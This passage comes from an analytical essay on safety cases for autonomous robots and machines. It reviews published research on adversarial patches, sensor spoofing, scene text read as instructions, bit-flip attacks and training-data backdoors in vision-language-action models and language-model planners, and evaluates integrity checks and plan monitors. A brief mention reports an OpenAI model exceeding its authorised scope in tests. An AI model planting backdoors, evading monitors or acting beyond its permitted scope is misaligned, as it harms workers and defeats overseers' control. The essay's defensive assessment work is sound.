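Fusion is much more useful against an attack that can only blind one of the sensors. The machine then misses a person only if the other sensor also fails by chance, so the attack adds 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the original figure. This assumes that the machine stops if either sensor detects somebody. If the software follows the LiDAR whenever the two disagree, an attack that always blinds the LiDAR adds the full 10⁻⁴, a thousand times more. A safety case that relies on two sensors therefore has to specify how the software resolves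 disagreements between them.

Zhang and colleagues describe two attacks, carried out in research settings, on systems that combine camera and LiDAR data. One used a physical object designed to escape detection by both sensors at once. The other altered only the LiDAR data but made it dominate the combined result. Two sensors of the same type may offer even less protection. According to Sato and colleagues, probably only one LiDAR covers each area around a car, because overlapping beams interfere with each other, so a car with several LiDARs may have no backup LiDAR for the area ahead.

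Loud sound at the right frequency can disturb the small inertial sensors that keep a drone stable. Some drones' flight controllers therefore combine several sensors that resonate at different frequencies, so a single tone is unlikely to affect them all.

Although the hypothetical robot's scanner and cameras work on different principles, only the cameras cover shelf height, where the arm moves. The calculation for two sensors therefore does not apply to a worker who leans in at that height.

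### Patterns in the scene

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to cause errors in a vision model. Researchers have used such patterns to hide road signs from recognition software and to make it detect signs that do not exist. How well a pattern works depends partly on how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, while in a black-box attack, they have no access to its internals and may have to compute the pattern on a different model and hope it also works on the target. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model.

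In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues ran black-box tests on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They used three published methods for hiding signs and computed the patterns on two publicly available AI models. Two of the cars could recognise STOP signs and three could recognise speed limits, including one that could do both. Testing these five pairings of car and sign with each method and AI model gave 30 combinations. The researchers drove at 5 mph in a sunny rooftop car park and repeated each combination three times.

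The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved the same car's recognition of STOP signs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had tested how well the patterns carried over to other models. The published rates also did not show which method would do best. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one of the two successes came from the method with the lowest, 18.9%.

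Three runs are weak evidence about a single combination, because an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. The failures across four different cars are much better evidence that these methods do not transfer reliably. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems generous, because the estimate includes all sales of five brands, and they tested one model each from four of them.

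The average is also the wrong figure for a safety case, because a safety case concerns one particular machine. The manufacturer of the vulnerable car would have to address two attacks that reliably hid a STOP sign, however well its competitors' cars performed.

#### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Wang and colleagues think that stored detections may explain much of the low success rate. They showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to prevent every detection on the way, but needs only a single false detection to fake one.

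Suppose that the car has n independent opportunities to detect a sign, and that the attack works with probability p at each one. The chances of success are

- hiding a sign: pⁿ
- faking a sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With n = 10 opportunities per approach, a hiding pattern that works 90% of the time at each opportunity succeeds in only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of approaches. A fake sign that works 10% of the time succeeds in 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of them. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but they are far from it because successive images are so similar. If all the attempts in an approach succeeded or failed together, the rates would be 90% and 10%, so the true values probably lie in between.

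Wang and colleagues re-evaluated published attacks with a measure that takes memory into account. Some hiding attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% then succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even with white-box access. But memory cannot fully explain the results on real cars, because the car on which two attacks worked stores STOP signs, and every attack failed on the only car that did not store them.

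The same trade-off applies to detecting people. If the invented robot treated a worker as present for a few seconds after the last detection, an attacker would find it harder to hide someone from the robot but easier to halt it with a false detection. This matters wherever stopping is unsafe.

### Patterns and text aimed at robots

A vision-language-action model uses each camera image to choose the robot's next movement, so a patch in view can directly affect how the arm moves. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies whether one fixed patch can disrupt a whole task when the attacker has observed only the beginning. The attacker can query the model and use information from inside it, but cannot alter the model, the robot's controller or its commands. This grey-box attack requires far more access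 than the tests on cars allowed. It is plausible against a robot that runs a publicly available model, but much less so if the manufacturer keeps the model secret.

In simulated manipulation tasks, the researchers attacked four versions of the OpenVLA model. When they computed the patch from the first 40 frames of a task, 72% to 90% of attempts failed, depending on the task group. With only the first 10 frames, 33% to 83% failed, and in the group with the lowest failure rate the new method did no better than older ones. The paper also reports that patches considerably reduced task success on physical robots.

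The simulated failure rates include attempts that would have failed without a patch. The patch's effect is the failure rate with the patch in view minus the normal failure rate. For example, if a robot normally fails 20% of its tasks and fails 72% with the patch, the patch adds 52 percentage points. A good test would also include a random pattern of the same size, since covering part of the scene can itself cause failures.

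A failed task can be harmless, as when an arm reaches past a tote. But Wang and colleagues designed their patches partly to make the arm change direction abruptly, which could injure a worker leaning into the shelf. Although they report no injury rate, their results undermine any claim that the model will control the arm predictably whatever is in view. The limits on the arm's speed and force therefore have to hold regardless of what the model does.

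#### Text that a model reads as an instruction

Text in the scene may require much less knowledge of the model than a patch does. Wang and colleagues describe a vision-language-action model as a function

a = f(x, l),

where a is the robot's action, x is the camera image and l is the instruction. The safety case for the invented robot assumes that l comes from the fleet server or the operator. A notice taped to a tote reaches the model as part of x. If the model has learned to read, it may treat those words as an instruction too, because nothing in the formula separates text to be obeyed from text that merely happens to be in view.

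The robot could then carry out an order that nobody with authority gave, even though the fleet server's messages were genuine and arrived on time. Network authentication would not prevent this, so the problem belongs under perception, although its effect resembles that of a forged command. Wang and colleagues cite research on physical-world "jailbreaks" as evidence of weaknesses in how robots controlled by language models follow instructions. A robot's susceptibility depends on its model and training, so its designers would have to test it.

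Self-driving cars have a harder version of this problem because they are supposed to obey signs, and anyone can put up a sign. The designers of a warehouse robot can decide that text in the scene never counts as an instruction. To test whether the robot follows that rule, they could place harmless notices in its view, then blank sheets of paper, and compare its movements. A good result would apply only to the wordings, languages and positions they tried. The scanner and its controller do not read text, so they offer stronger protection for anyone in the scanner's zone.

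### Consistency checks

An attack often affects only some of a machine's sensors, so engineers can look for contradictions between them. Yahia and colleagues tested their mirrors on a car running Autoware. The reflections produced a false obstacle that the detection software labelled a car with up to 74% confidence. A camera pointed at the same spot would show no car. The researchers propose a monitor that flags such contradictions and slows the vehicle until further readings resolve them.

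However, sensors also disagree when no one is attacking them. In poor light, a camera may miss an obstacle that the LiDAR detects clearly, and a simple check would then dismiss it as false. A reflective road sign can show up clearly in a camera image but return few laser points. Yahia and colleagues argue from examples like these and describe the monitor only as a concept, so its false alarm rate is unknown. But they make a good case against discarding an obstacle just because a second sensor has not confirmed it. Slowing the machine down first is safer, if the resulting delays are tolerable.

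They also tried a thermal camera, which showed a mirror on the road as a cool rectangle and showed nothing at the position of the false car. A thermal camera would work well for confirming that a person is present, at least when the surroundings are cooler than a human body. It is less suitable for ruling out an object, because a cardboard box at the same temperature as the floor could also be invisible to it.

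Other checks compare readings over time. A real object does not jump several metres between frames, and it blocks the view of whatever is behind it. Zhang and colleagues list defences that check LiDAR data for violations of these rules, and camera data for detections that flicker or do not fit the scene. Sato and colleagues expect that software could easily recognise the random points left by their removal attacks. These checks work best against attacks whose effects vary between frames. A printed patch stays in place, so its effect on the model may be steady enough to pass.

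A machine can also check its position against its own motion. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and wheel sensors count turns, so together they provide an estimate of movement that does not depend on the surroundings. Nagata and colleagues built a defence that compares this estimate with the one from LiDAR. It computes

D = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂,

where E₁ measures the disagreement in direction, E₂ measures the disagreement in speed, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. If D exceeds a threshold, the system ignores the LiDAR position and relies on the inertial estimate until the attack ends.

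In simulation, 96% of the defence's alarms were genuine (a precision of 0.96), and it raised an alarm for 97% of the errors caused by attacks (a recall of 0.97). Precision would be lower in a warehouse where attacks are rare, because false alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms. The researchers say it is difficult to choose the best weights for a route they do not know in advance.

Two of the three attacked positioning programs already combined LiDAR with inertial data, yet the attack succeeded against both. The combined position included the error, but comparing the two sources separately revealed that they disagreed. A team that already has both sensors may therefore gain more from comparing their data independently than from adding another input to the fusion software.

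The threshold allows slow attacks. If the invented robot's check ignored speed differences below 0.05 m/s, an attacker who stayed just under that limit could build up a position error of 3 m in about a minute. Fixed markers at known places would reduce this error. With a marker every 20 m, a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s would correct its position about every 13 seconds, so the hidden error could reach only about 0.67 m between markers. The attacker could cause a larger error only by also tampering with the markers or by keeping the robot moving slowly between them.

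## Unauthorised changes to firmware and models

The second assumption in the invented robot's safety case is that the installed software and model are the versions the assessors examined. The test results apply only to those versions.

This assumption can become false without any unauthorised act. Suppose the manufacturer approves and installs a new version of the model that grasps totes better, but nobody repeats the tests for detecting people at shelf height. Everyone involved was authorised to act as they did, so this is not a security condition. But the old results don't support the claim about people at shelf height until somebody repeats the tests or shows that the update could not have affected the results.

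An unauthorised change to the robot after the assessment is a security condition. The assessed version still exists, so comparing the robot with it can reveal the change.

A model that somebody altered before the assessment is harder to deal with. An attacker who tampers with a model's training can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The assessors then test and approve the altered model. The deployed robot runs the version they assessed, so it passes every identity check. The test results are genuine but misleading, because no test included the trigger.

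### Settings, calibration and firmware

A harmful change can be as small as one number in a settings file, as the example of the invented robot's top speed showed.

Calibration values, which convert a sensor's raw readings into distances, are just as sensitive. If someone changes one so that everything appears 0.3 m farther away than it is, the scanner reacts to a person at 2.9 m instead of 3.2 m. That is too late even if the scanner makes no other error, because the robot and the person together cover 2.97 m before the robot stops. A file check that covers the program but not the calibration data would not detect the change.

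Altered firmware can be worse, because firmware often runs the diagnostics too. A scanner with altered firmware could report that it passed a self-test it never ran. An intruder might install such firmware with a cable or through the update server, and someone who takes over a robot wirelessly may also be able to replace its software.

### The Triton attack on safety controllers

In 2017, attackers used malware known as Triton to tamper with the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These controllers belonged to a safety instrumented system, which shuts down an industrial process when it becomes dangerous. Nozomi Networks' *TRITON* (2018) calls such systems the last line of automated safety defence.

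The attackers gained remote access to an engineering workstation and used it to reprogram the controllers, according to the security firm FireEye, quoted in CircleID's *Triton cyberattack causes disruption to critical infrastructure* (2017). Some controllers then went into a safe state and shut down the process. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* attributes the shutdown to a failed validation check of the application code, which is supposed to be identical on the controllers' redundant processors.

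Mandiant, the FireEye subsidiary that investigated, had "moderate confidence" that the attackers were developing a way to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down inadvertently, The Washington Times (2017) reported. The attackers had also prepared to hide their work. MITRE, a research organisation that catalogues attack techniques, records that if the malware failed, it would return the controller to normal running. If the controller did not recover in time, the malware would overwrite the malicious program with invalid data.

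For a safety case, the incident is good evidence that somebody can reprogram a safety controller on a working site, and that a shutdown can limit the consequences. It is much weaker evidence that redundancy protects against reprogramming. Comparing processors detects disagreement between them, which a random fault usually causes. If the attackers had loaded the same altered program onto every processor without an error, the copies would have matched and the comparison would not have detected the change.

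The reliability figures for such a controller also lose their meaning while somebody else's program is running on it. Suppose a safety function reduces risk by a factor of 2,000, which falls within SIL 3, and that an attacker disables it for 1% of the time, or just under four days a year. Its average risk reduction is then

1 / (0.99/2,000 + 0.01) ≈ 95,

which is only SIL 1. More reliable hardware could not raise this figure above 100. The true figure may be lower still, since an attacker who controls the safety function may also be able to create the dangerous situation it was meant to prevent.

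### One controller, several assumptions

Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017), in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, studied the computer that turns an operator's commands into a robot arm's movements. They set three requirements for any industrial robot: it should sense its environment precisely, execute its control logic correctly and keep human operators safe. They showed how an attacker could exploit software vulnerabilities to violate these requirements.

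A safety case might support each requirement with separate evidence, such as a calibration record, a software test and a check of the protective stop. If all three depend on the same controller, anyone who alters it can invalidate all the evidence at once. The controller is then a common cause of failure, even though the safety case lists the three claims as independent.

Trend Micro's *Rogue Robots*, a report on the same research, describes five classes of attack and says that the software on industrial robots was outdated. According to Trend Micro, the robot maker ABB welcomed the findings and began work on a response for its current products. The experiments covered one widespread robot model. The researchers regarded its architecture as typical but still planned to confirm this on other vendors' controllers, according to their conclusion, which is reproduced in Boing Boing's *Industrial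 robotics security is really, really terrible* (2017). The study is nine years old, so it provides little evidence of how vulnerable any current product is, but the point about shared controllers does not depend on the product's age.

### Flipped bits in a model's memory

A learned model consists mostly of numbers called weights. To save memory, a robot may store each weight as an 8-bit integer q between −128 and 127, and multiply it by a scale s to recover the weight:

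w = q × s.

If one of q's eight bits flips, q changes by up to 128. Memory faults sometimes flip bits at random, and an attacker can flip them deliberately using Rowhammer, a method that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared chosen bit flips with random ones. In simulation, a version of OpenVLA normally completed 88% of one group of tasks. After three chosen flips, it completed none of 50 attempts, and in three other task groups one to five flips were enough. After 300 random flips, it still completed 80% of the first group, and the average over five sets of random flips was 90%.

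Each of the three chosen flips was in a layer that strongly influences the robot's movements. Together they caused only a modest error at each step, but the errors built up over about 200 steps. Disrupting two other models, which compute each movement in several passes, took roughly 100 to 300 chosen flips.

For a safety case, the contrast with random flips matters more than the exact numbers. An engineer who injects 300 random memory faults and sees the robot keep working has good evidence that it tolerates random faults, but almost no evidence that it would withstand an attacker, who needs only a few flips and chooses them with full knowledge of the model.

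The researchers also tested a real robot arm on placing a block in a bowl. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with its normal model, 16 of 20 after 100 random changes, and none of 20 after 100 chosen changes. They wrote the altered values into the model themselves, so the trial doesn't show whether an attacker could corrupt the weights through hardware faults. Gao and colleagues note that earlier hardware experiments produced about as many flips as their most fragile models would need, though whether an attacker can reach the right bits depends on the device. They make no such claim for attacks that need 100 flips or more.

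They also assume that an untrusted program shares the robot's memory and that the memory has no effective integrity protection. If the invented robot's computer runs only the manufacturer's software, an attacker would first have to get a program onto it. Replacing the whole model file might then be easier than changing the model in memory, but a file check could reveal the replacement and would not reveal a change in memory.

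#### Corruption that stays hidden

Because a robot that fails every task will soon be taken out of service, Gao and colleagues tried to find bit flips that would disrupt the robot only when it saw a checkerboard pattern. They failed because the robot's normal performance also collapsed.

The attack in *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 68 bit flips. Some of them make one part of the model respond to a chosen object, and the rest amplify that response until it disturbs the robot's movements. When the object is absent, the response stays close to zero. Across two models and four groups of simulated tasks, the attack success rate was between 90% and 100%, while the robot's task success rate in normal scenes fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

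The trigger in the detailed tests was a red mug. With an unrotated red mug in view, the robot completed no tasks. With a green mug it completed 94% to 98% of tasks, depending on how the mug stood, but with an orange mug it completed only 65% to 83%. A test team that tried many coloured objects might therefore notice that something was wrong without using a red mug.

This attack also requires complete knowledge of the model, and the experiments took place in simulation. Somebody can make the change after the assessment, which is an ordinary breach of the second assumption, but repeating the original tests would probably not reveal it.

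### Backdoors planted during training

*AttackVLA* (2025), a comparison of attacks on vision-language-action models, found that all backdoor attacks on these models up to then relied on poisoned training data. The attacker needs access to the training, which is plausible when a robot company outsources it.

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a total error. For a backdoored model, that total can take the form

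E = E_normal + λE_trigger,

where E_normal measures mistakes in ordinary scenes, E_trigger measures how far the model is from misbehaving when the trigger is present, and λ sets the balance between them. The attacker wants both to be small. An ordinary acceptance test measures only the first, and the attacker has been reducing that as well. Normal test scores are therefore part of the attacker's goal, and they cannot count as evidence that there is no backdoor.

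*BadVLA* (2025) reports how well this works on OpenVLA in four groups of simulated tasks. The triggers were a block of pixels added to the image, a red mug and a red stick. The success rates below are the lowest and highest across the four groups:

| Trigger | Original model, trigger in view | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel block | 95–98% | 95–97% | 0% |
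| Red mug | 93–97% | 95–100% | 0–5% |
| Red stick | 95–97% | 93–100% | 0–5% |

The original model worked well even with the same objects in view. Without a trigger, the backdoored model did about as well as the original, and slightly better in some task groups. Even a trigger that covered 1% of the image had a meaningful effect, and the trigger's position made little difference.

Two simpler ways of poisoning the model left it unable to complete any task, with or without a trigger. A basic acceptance test would have caught both, so testing does protect against clumsy attackers.

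The paper's "attack success rate" combines two things. If the original model succeeds at rates c₀ without the trigger and t₀ with it, and the backdoored model at rates c and t, the attack success rate is

(1 − t/t₀) × c/c₀,

with a maximum of 100%. For the pixel block in the longest tasks, t is 0, c is 95.0% and c₀ is 96.7%, which gives 98.2%. A high value means that the robot fails on cue and otherwise works normally. It does not measure how often anyone would get hurt.

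The danger depends on what the robot does instead of its task. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors while a robot is running, shows three examples in simulation, including BadVLA, which makes the arm move away from the objects it should be handling, and DropVLA, which makes the gripper open partway through the task. DropVLA could endanger a worker if the invented robot were lifting a heavy tote above them.

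The third attack, GoBA, makes the robot pick up and carry a "toxic box" instead of the objects its user asked for. The trigger is an ordinary physical object. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, explains that the attacker plants the association between the trigger and the behaviour through the training data, and needs no access to the model once it is in use. Because the robot's movements stay smooth and purposeful, a monitor that checks for jerky or aimless motion would probably miss the attack. To detect it, a monitor would have to compare what the robot is carrying with what its user requested.

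### A compromised task planner

Some robots use a large language model to write a plan, which other software carries out step by step. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in these planners in *MuTRAP*, a paper accepted for the 2026 IROS robotics conference.

In this setup, the language model runs on a central server and stays unaltered. Each robot adds a "soft prompt", a small set of learned numbers that adapts the shared model to a job such as kitchen work. The attacker either supplies poisoned training data for the soft prompt or interferes with the training itself. Checking the large model would therefore not reveal the attack. The safety case has to identify every learned component the robot uses, however small.

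The triggers were words chosen by an optimisation procedure. The researchers tested seven language models with two triggers each. When a trigger was present, 97.3% to 100% of the harmful steps appeared in the plans. With normal instructions, the plans contained almost no harmful steps ("clean data accuracy" was 99.4% to 100%), but this metric does not measure whether the plans worked.

The researchers ran plans for six household tasks in a simulator. Averaged over the tasks, five uncompromised planners succeeded in 37% to 69% of attempts. After the attack, all five had slightly higher averages, although results for individual tasks rose or fell by large amounts. A buyer who compared averages would have had no reason to reject the compromised version. Planners that fail this often are not yet ready for industrial use, so the study is better evidence of what tests can miss than of the risk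 in any deployed robot.

In a physical demonstration, the researchers told a robot to serve an apple and added the trigger word "herical". The robot took a toy knife and made a cutting movement on a toy hand. Patel (2026), in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*, reports a different trigger, the letters "CF". Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, told Patel that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one from a third party.

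Backdoors can also respond to words that are not triggers. In tests of one planner with ten triggers chosen without optimisation, unrelated words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. With optimised triggers, the rate was at most 2.5% with ten triggers and 1.6% with twenty. A test team could therefore look for backdoors by adding unusual words to ordinary instructions. At a rate of 1.6%, 200 independent attempts would have a 1 − 0.984²⁰⁰ ≈ 96% chance of producing at least one harmful plan. A planner with fewer triggers might react to unrelated words less often, so a clean result would not rule out a backdoor.

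#### Checking the plan before the robot acts

The same group proposed *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a defence that does not need to find the backdoor. It uses a second language model to check whether a plan is harmful. The system first filters out objects unrelated to the plan. It then examines one action at a time, updates its description of the room after each, and stops the robot at the first action it classifies as malicious. The running description is meant to catch harm that no single step reveals, such as putting medicine in a box and later throwing the box away.

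To test this, the researchers inserted 91 harmful behaviours into plans drawn from 750 harmless ones. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method in which the judge reads the whole plan at once. With the simpler method, at least 90% of each judge model's alarms were genuine, but the share of harmful plans detected ranged from 51% to 96% across the six models.

PROTEA helped the weaker judges find more harmful plans, but mostly added false alarms for the three stronger ones. With Grok-3-mini as the judge, the share of alarms that were genuine fell from 93% to 69%, while the share of harmful plans detected stayed at about 95%. The judge treated actions such as walking towards a rubbish bin as suspicious in themselves.

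Even the simpler method could stop a robot too often. If half the plans in the test had been harmful, Grok-3-mini's results would mean that it rejected about 7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a robot given 500 harmless plans a day would stop about 36 times. With PROTEA, the share rejected would be about 43%. An operator who sees that many false alarms is likely to start overriding them.

Altaweel and colleagues assume that the judge is trustworthy and has an accurate description of the room. Manipulated perception would make that description unreliable, and a judge from the same supplier as the planner might share its backdoor. The method also needs a written plan, but the invented robot's model turns images directly into movements. A plan checker could examine the tasks the robot receives but not how it moves its arm.

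### How many tests would meet a trigger?

Suppose that a backdoor's trigger appears by chance in 1 of 100,000 scenes. In n independent tests, the expected number of encounters is n/100,000, and the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ.

| Clean tests | Expected encounters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 18,500 | 0.185 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |

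The second row is the number of simulations Zhao and colleagues ran for each model in their default setting. That many runs would be a large test programme for a physical robot, but a fleet in daily use meets far more scenes than any test programme. If 50 robots each meet 2,000 scenes a day, the fleet should come across the trigger about once a day, even if the attacker never presents it.

Testers may also fail to recognise the trigger when a test includes it. If the robot normally fails 5% of its tasks, 300,000 tests produce about 15,000 ordinary failures, and the three caused by the backdoor look much like the rest. Somebody would have to notice that the same object was present in all three.

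A larger test programme would not fix this, because the attacker decides how rare the trigger is. After a successful programme of 300,000 tests, the team could claim that harmful behaviour is rare in scenes like those tested. That claim may well be true, but it stops being relevant once somebody deliberately places the trigger on a shelf.

### What each check can detect

Six common checks differ in which changes they can reveal. The table considers four changes to the invented robot:

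| Check | File replaced on the robot | Weights altered in memory | Backdoor planted before assessment | Approved update that nobody reassessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Yes | No | No | Yes, if compared with the assessed version |
| Signed updates | Only if it arrives as an update | No | No | No |
| Secure start-up | Yes, at the next start | No | No | No |
| Attestation | Yes, if it covers the file | Only if it measures memory again | No | Yes, if compared with the assessed version |
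| Model signing | Yes, for model files | No | No | No |
| Behavioural re-test | If ordinary behaviour changes | If ordinary behaviour changes | Seldom | If ordinary behaviour changes |

A file hash is a short number computed from a file. With a good cryptographic hash, nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same number, so a match shows that the file is identical to the reference, though not that the reference was safe. The result can't be trusted if an intruder can change the stored reference or the program that makes the comparison.

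The manufacturer signs each update file with a secret key, and the robot rejects files without a valid signature. A valid signature shows that somebody with the key approved that exact file, but that person could be an insider or a thief. An old version also keeps its valid signature after weaknesses are discovered in it. The check does not cover settings that a technician changes through the maintenance port.

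Secure start-up begins with code that nobody can easily alter. Each piece of software then checks the next before handing over control. This ensures that the robot started with approved software, provided that the checks extend to the settings, the calibration data and the model. A chain that ends at the operating system leaves all three unchecked. Secure start-up also does not check for later changes, and a robot may run for weeks between restarts.

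Attestation gives a remote checker cryptographic proof of which software or model a machine has loaded. Protected hardware on the robot signs a list of hashes together with a random number from the checker, so that an intruder cannot reuse an old answer. The fleet server could then refuse to assign tasks to a robot whose list differs from the assessed one. Attestation is the most useful identity check for an authorised update because the server can compare the robot with a list that the assessment team controls, rather than with a list of everything the manufacturer has ever signed.

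An attestation covers only the moment of measurement. If the invented robot measures the model weights in its memory every ten minutes, an alteration made at a random moment lasts about five minutes on average before the next measurement. If the altered model were as dangerous as the wrong speed setting, one such alteration a year would use up all the exposure that the safety target allows. An attacker who altered the weights just after a measurement would have the full ten minutes before the next one.

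Measuring more often takes more computing time. If the robot can process 1 GB per second, a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights takes about seven seconds to check. Gao and colleagues estimate that storing one check byte for every eight bytes of such a model would add about 0.9 GB, not counting the overhead of using the check bytes. They also tested protecting only the most sensitive layer, which contains 3.1% of the weights. With that layer protected, the robot still completed 60% of its tasks after 100 bit flips chosen to avoid it, whereas an unprotected model failed completely after three. For one of the models that compute movements in several passes, protecting 14% of the part that generates actions did not work. A team would therefore need to find the sensitive layers of its own model before relying on partial protection.

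Model signing uses the same method as signed updates but applies it to a model's weights. It lets a buyer confirm that the file came from the named developer and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. If poisoned training data gave the model a backdoor before signing, the signature will still be valid. Records of who trained the model, and on which data, give an assessor a starting point for investigating possible poisoning.

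Behavioural re-tests measure what the robot does, so they can detect harmful changes that no identity check covers. They would immediately catch the flips that made every task fail, but small differences take many runs to detect. If a robot's success rate fell from 96% to 94.5%, a team would need roughly 3,100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Something other than an unauthorised change might also have caused a drop of that size.

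Comparing exact outputs should be much more sensitive to changes made after the assessment than comparing success rates. The team stores a set of camera images and the movements the assessed model computed for them, and the robot repeats the calculation at intervals. Even a hidden backdoor planted through bit flips would probably alter some of the computed movements slightly. Running the calculation on different hardware also produces small differences, so the team would have to measure that variation first. This comparison cannot reveal a backdoor that was present before the assessment, because the stored movements came from the same backdoored model.

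## Acting with more autonomy than was assessed

The third assumption in the invented robot's safety case is that the robot keeps to its assessed tasks, limits and supervision, such as its top speed and the operator's approval for each entry to the packing area. Somebody can make this assumption false by letting the robot do more than was assessed, without deceiving a sensor or replacing the model.

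This can be called "autonomy escalation", a term that no standard seems to define, although several define autonomy itself. A draft aviation lexicon from BSI (2024), Britain's standards body, describes autonomy as a scale of human oversight and control. Correa-Jullian, Grimstad and colleagues (2023) explain in *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* that such scales mostly differ in how they divide tasks between people and machines. One from 1978 has ten levels, and the car industry's has six. These scales can rank machines by autonomy, but they can't show whether a machine has more autonomy than its assessors examined.

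The definition used here is therefore a working one. Autonomy escalation occurs when a machine acts, or gains permission to act, beyond what its safety case assumed, and nobody responsible for the safety case has approved the difference. It can do so in three dimensions:

- Domain: the machine works in more places, in more conditions or on more tasks.
- Authority: it may move faster, use more force or control other equipment.
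- Supervision: people check less of what it does, or have less time to intervene.

A machine acts with more autonomy than was assessed if it exceeds the assessed limits in one respect, even if it becomes more cautious in another. A robot that enters an unassessed hall at half speed may well be safe there, but somebody still has to show that it is.

### What counts as escalation

An approved upgrade can widen the same limits without being an escalation. If the manufacturer raises the hypothetical robot's load limit from 15 to 20 kg and the assurance team repeats the braking tests before release, the safety case changes along with the robot. A more capable model is not an escalation either if it stays within the existing limits. It may break the assumption that the installed model is the one that was assessed, but the robot still goes to the same places at the same speed and requests the same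 approvals.

Mode confusion is harder to separate from escalation. An operator may believe that the robot is waiting for approval when it has already started moving. Such errors are likely during transitions between levels of autonomy, and Correa-Jullian and colleagues note that the previous year's workshop had called for more work on these transitions. If the robot is in a mode that the assessors examined, the confusion is a human error that the hazard analysis should have covered. But if somebody had tampered with the display so that it showed the wrong mode, it would be an escalation, because the robot would have less supervision than the safety case assumed.

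Escalation can also occur without an attacker. Reuters reported in September 2026 that an OpenAI model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Such cases, however, involved software agents, not physical machines.

Suppose a shift manager switches off the example robot's approval step to clear a backlog. The robot's domain and authority stay the same, and only its supervision changes. Even if the manager was allowed to change that setting, the change is an escalation, because that permission doesn't extend to changing the safety case. If the step had stayed on and somebody had forged the operator's approvals, the problem would be a compromised command path.

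Another invented example is a planning agent in a chemical plant that reads production data and recommends temperatures, which an engineer enters by hand. An administrator then gives the agent write access to the plant controller so that it can enter the temperatures itself. This increases the agent's authority even if it never writes anything, because the safety case was written for an agent without write access. That is why the definition includes permission to act. Supervision also decreases, since nobody has to read a recommendation before it takes effect. By contrast, an undiscovered software flaw that would let the agent write to the controller is only a vulnerability until a person or the agent uses it.

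### Driver assistance beyond its approved limits

Cars with a removed region lock are harder to classify under the definition. In October 2026, Seoul police said they had booked 80 people for using unauthorised devices to switch on Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police book 80 people for illegally activating Tesla’s Full Self-Driving mode*. The police seized 21 devices. No court has yet decided whether the 80 people broke the law.

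According to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers*, Tesla builds the same computer into every car and uses a software lock to keep Full Self-Driving off where regulators have not approved it. Removing the lock widens the system's operating domain and can also increase its authority and reduce human supervision. Full Self-Driving still needs an attentive driver, but it can change lanes on its own and makes hands-free driving possible. Current Korean rules require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and operate the turn signals themselves, according to SlashGear's *80 Tesla Owners Arrested For Allegedly 'Jailbreaking' Full Self-Driving Mode*.

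However, legal approval is a poor guide to what anyone has assessed. A trade agreement exempts US-built Teslas from Korean safety certification, so their owners may use the feature, while owners of Chinese-built ones may not. Of the 229,311 Teslas on Korean roads in August 2026, 47,458 qualified. The exemption does not show that these cars drive themselves more safely in Korea than the others would. An assessor would need to know which cars and roads Tesla's own safety argument covers to decide whether an unlocked car has exceeded its assessed limits.

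The police said they had confirmed safety risks, including that the feature might misjudge driving conditions. The case is good evidence that owners will remove a limit they dislike. But the newspaper reports no test results or crashes, so the case is only weak evidence of how dangerous it is to remove the limit.

Other products only reduce the driver's supervision. In 2018, the US road safety regulator NHTSA sent a cease-and-desist letter to the company selling the Autopilot Buddy, a device that stopped Teslas from warning drivers who had taken their hands off the wheel. In NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018), the agency's deputy administrator said the device "disables an important safeguard". Tesla later added a camera that watches the driver. NDTV's *At $10, "The Rock" Will "Assist" You Drive Tesla, Fool Safety Cameras* reports that shops in China now sell cheap objects that fool the camera,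 and that one owner drove for up to 30 minutes without an alert. That figure comes from a single driver's account, and it isn't clear which driver-assistance feature he was using for the whole trip.

These products do not change the car's software, so an identity check such as a file hash would pass, and the car would register an attentive driver. They are also a form of manipulated perception, but a team that looks for perception attacks only on outward-facing sensors would miss them because they target the sensor that monitors the driver. Such products have existed for eight years, so a safety case that relies on an attentive driver should include an estimate of how often drivers will defeat the attention check.

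### Why the evidence no longer applies

Suppose that a machine faces n situations per hour in which its plan could endanger someone. In a share u of them the plan is unsafe, and a person catches a share c of the unsafe plans in time. The machine then carries out unsafe plans at the rate

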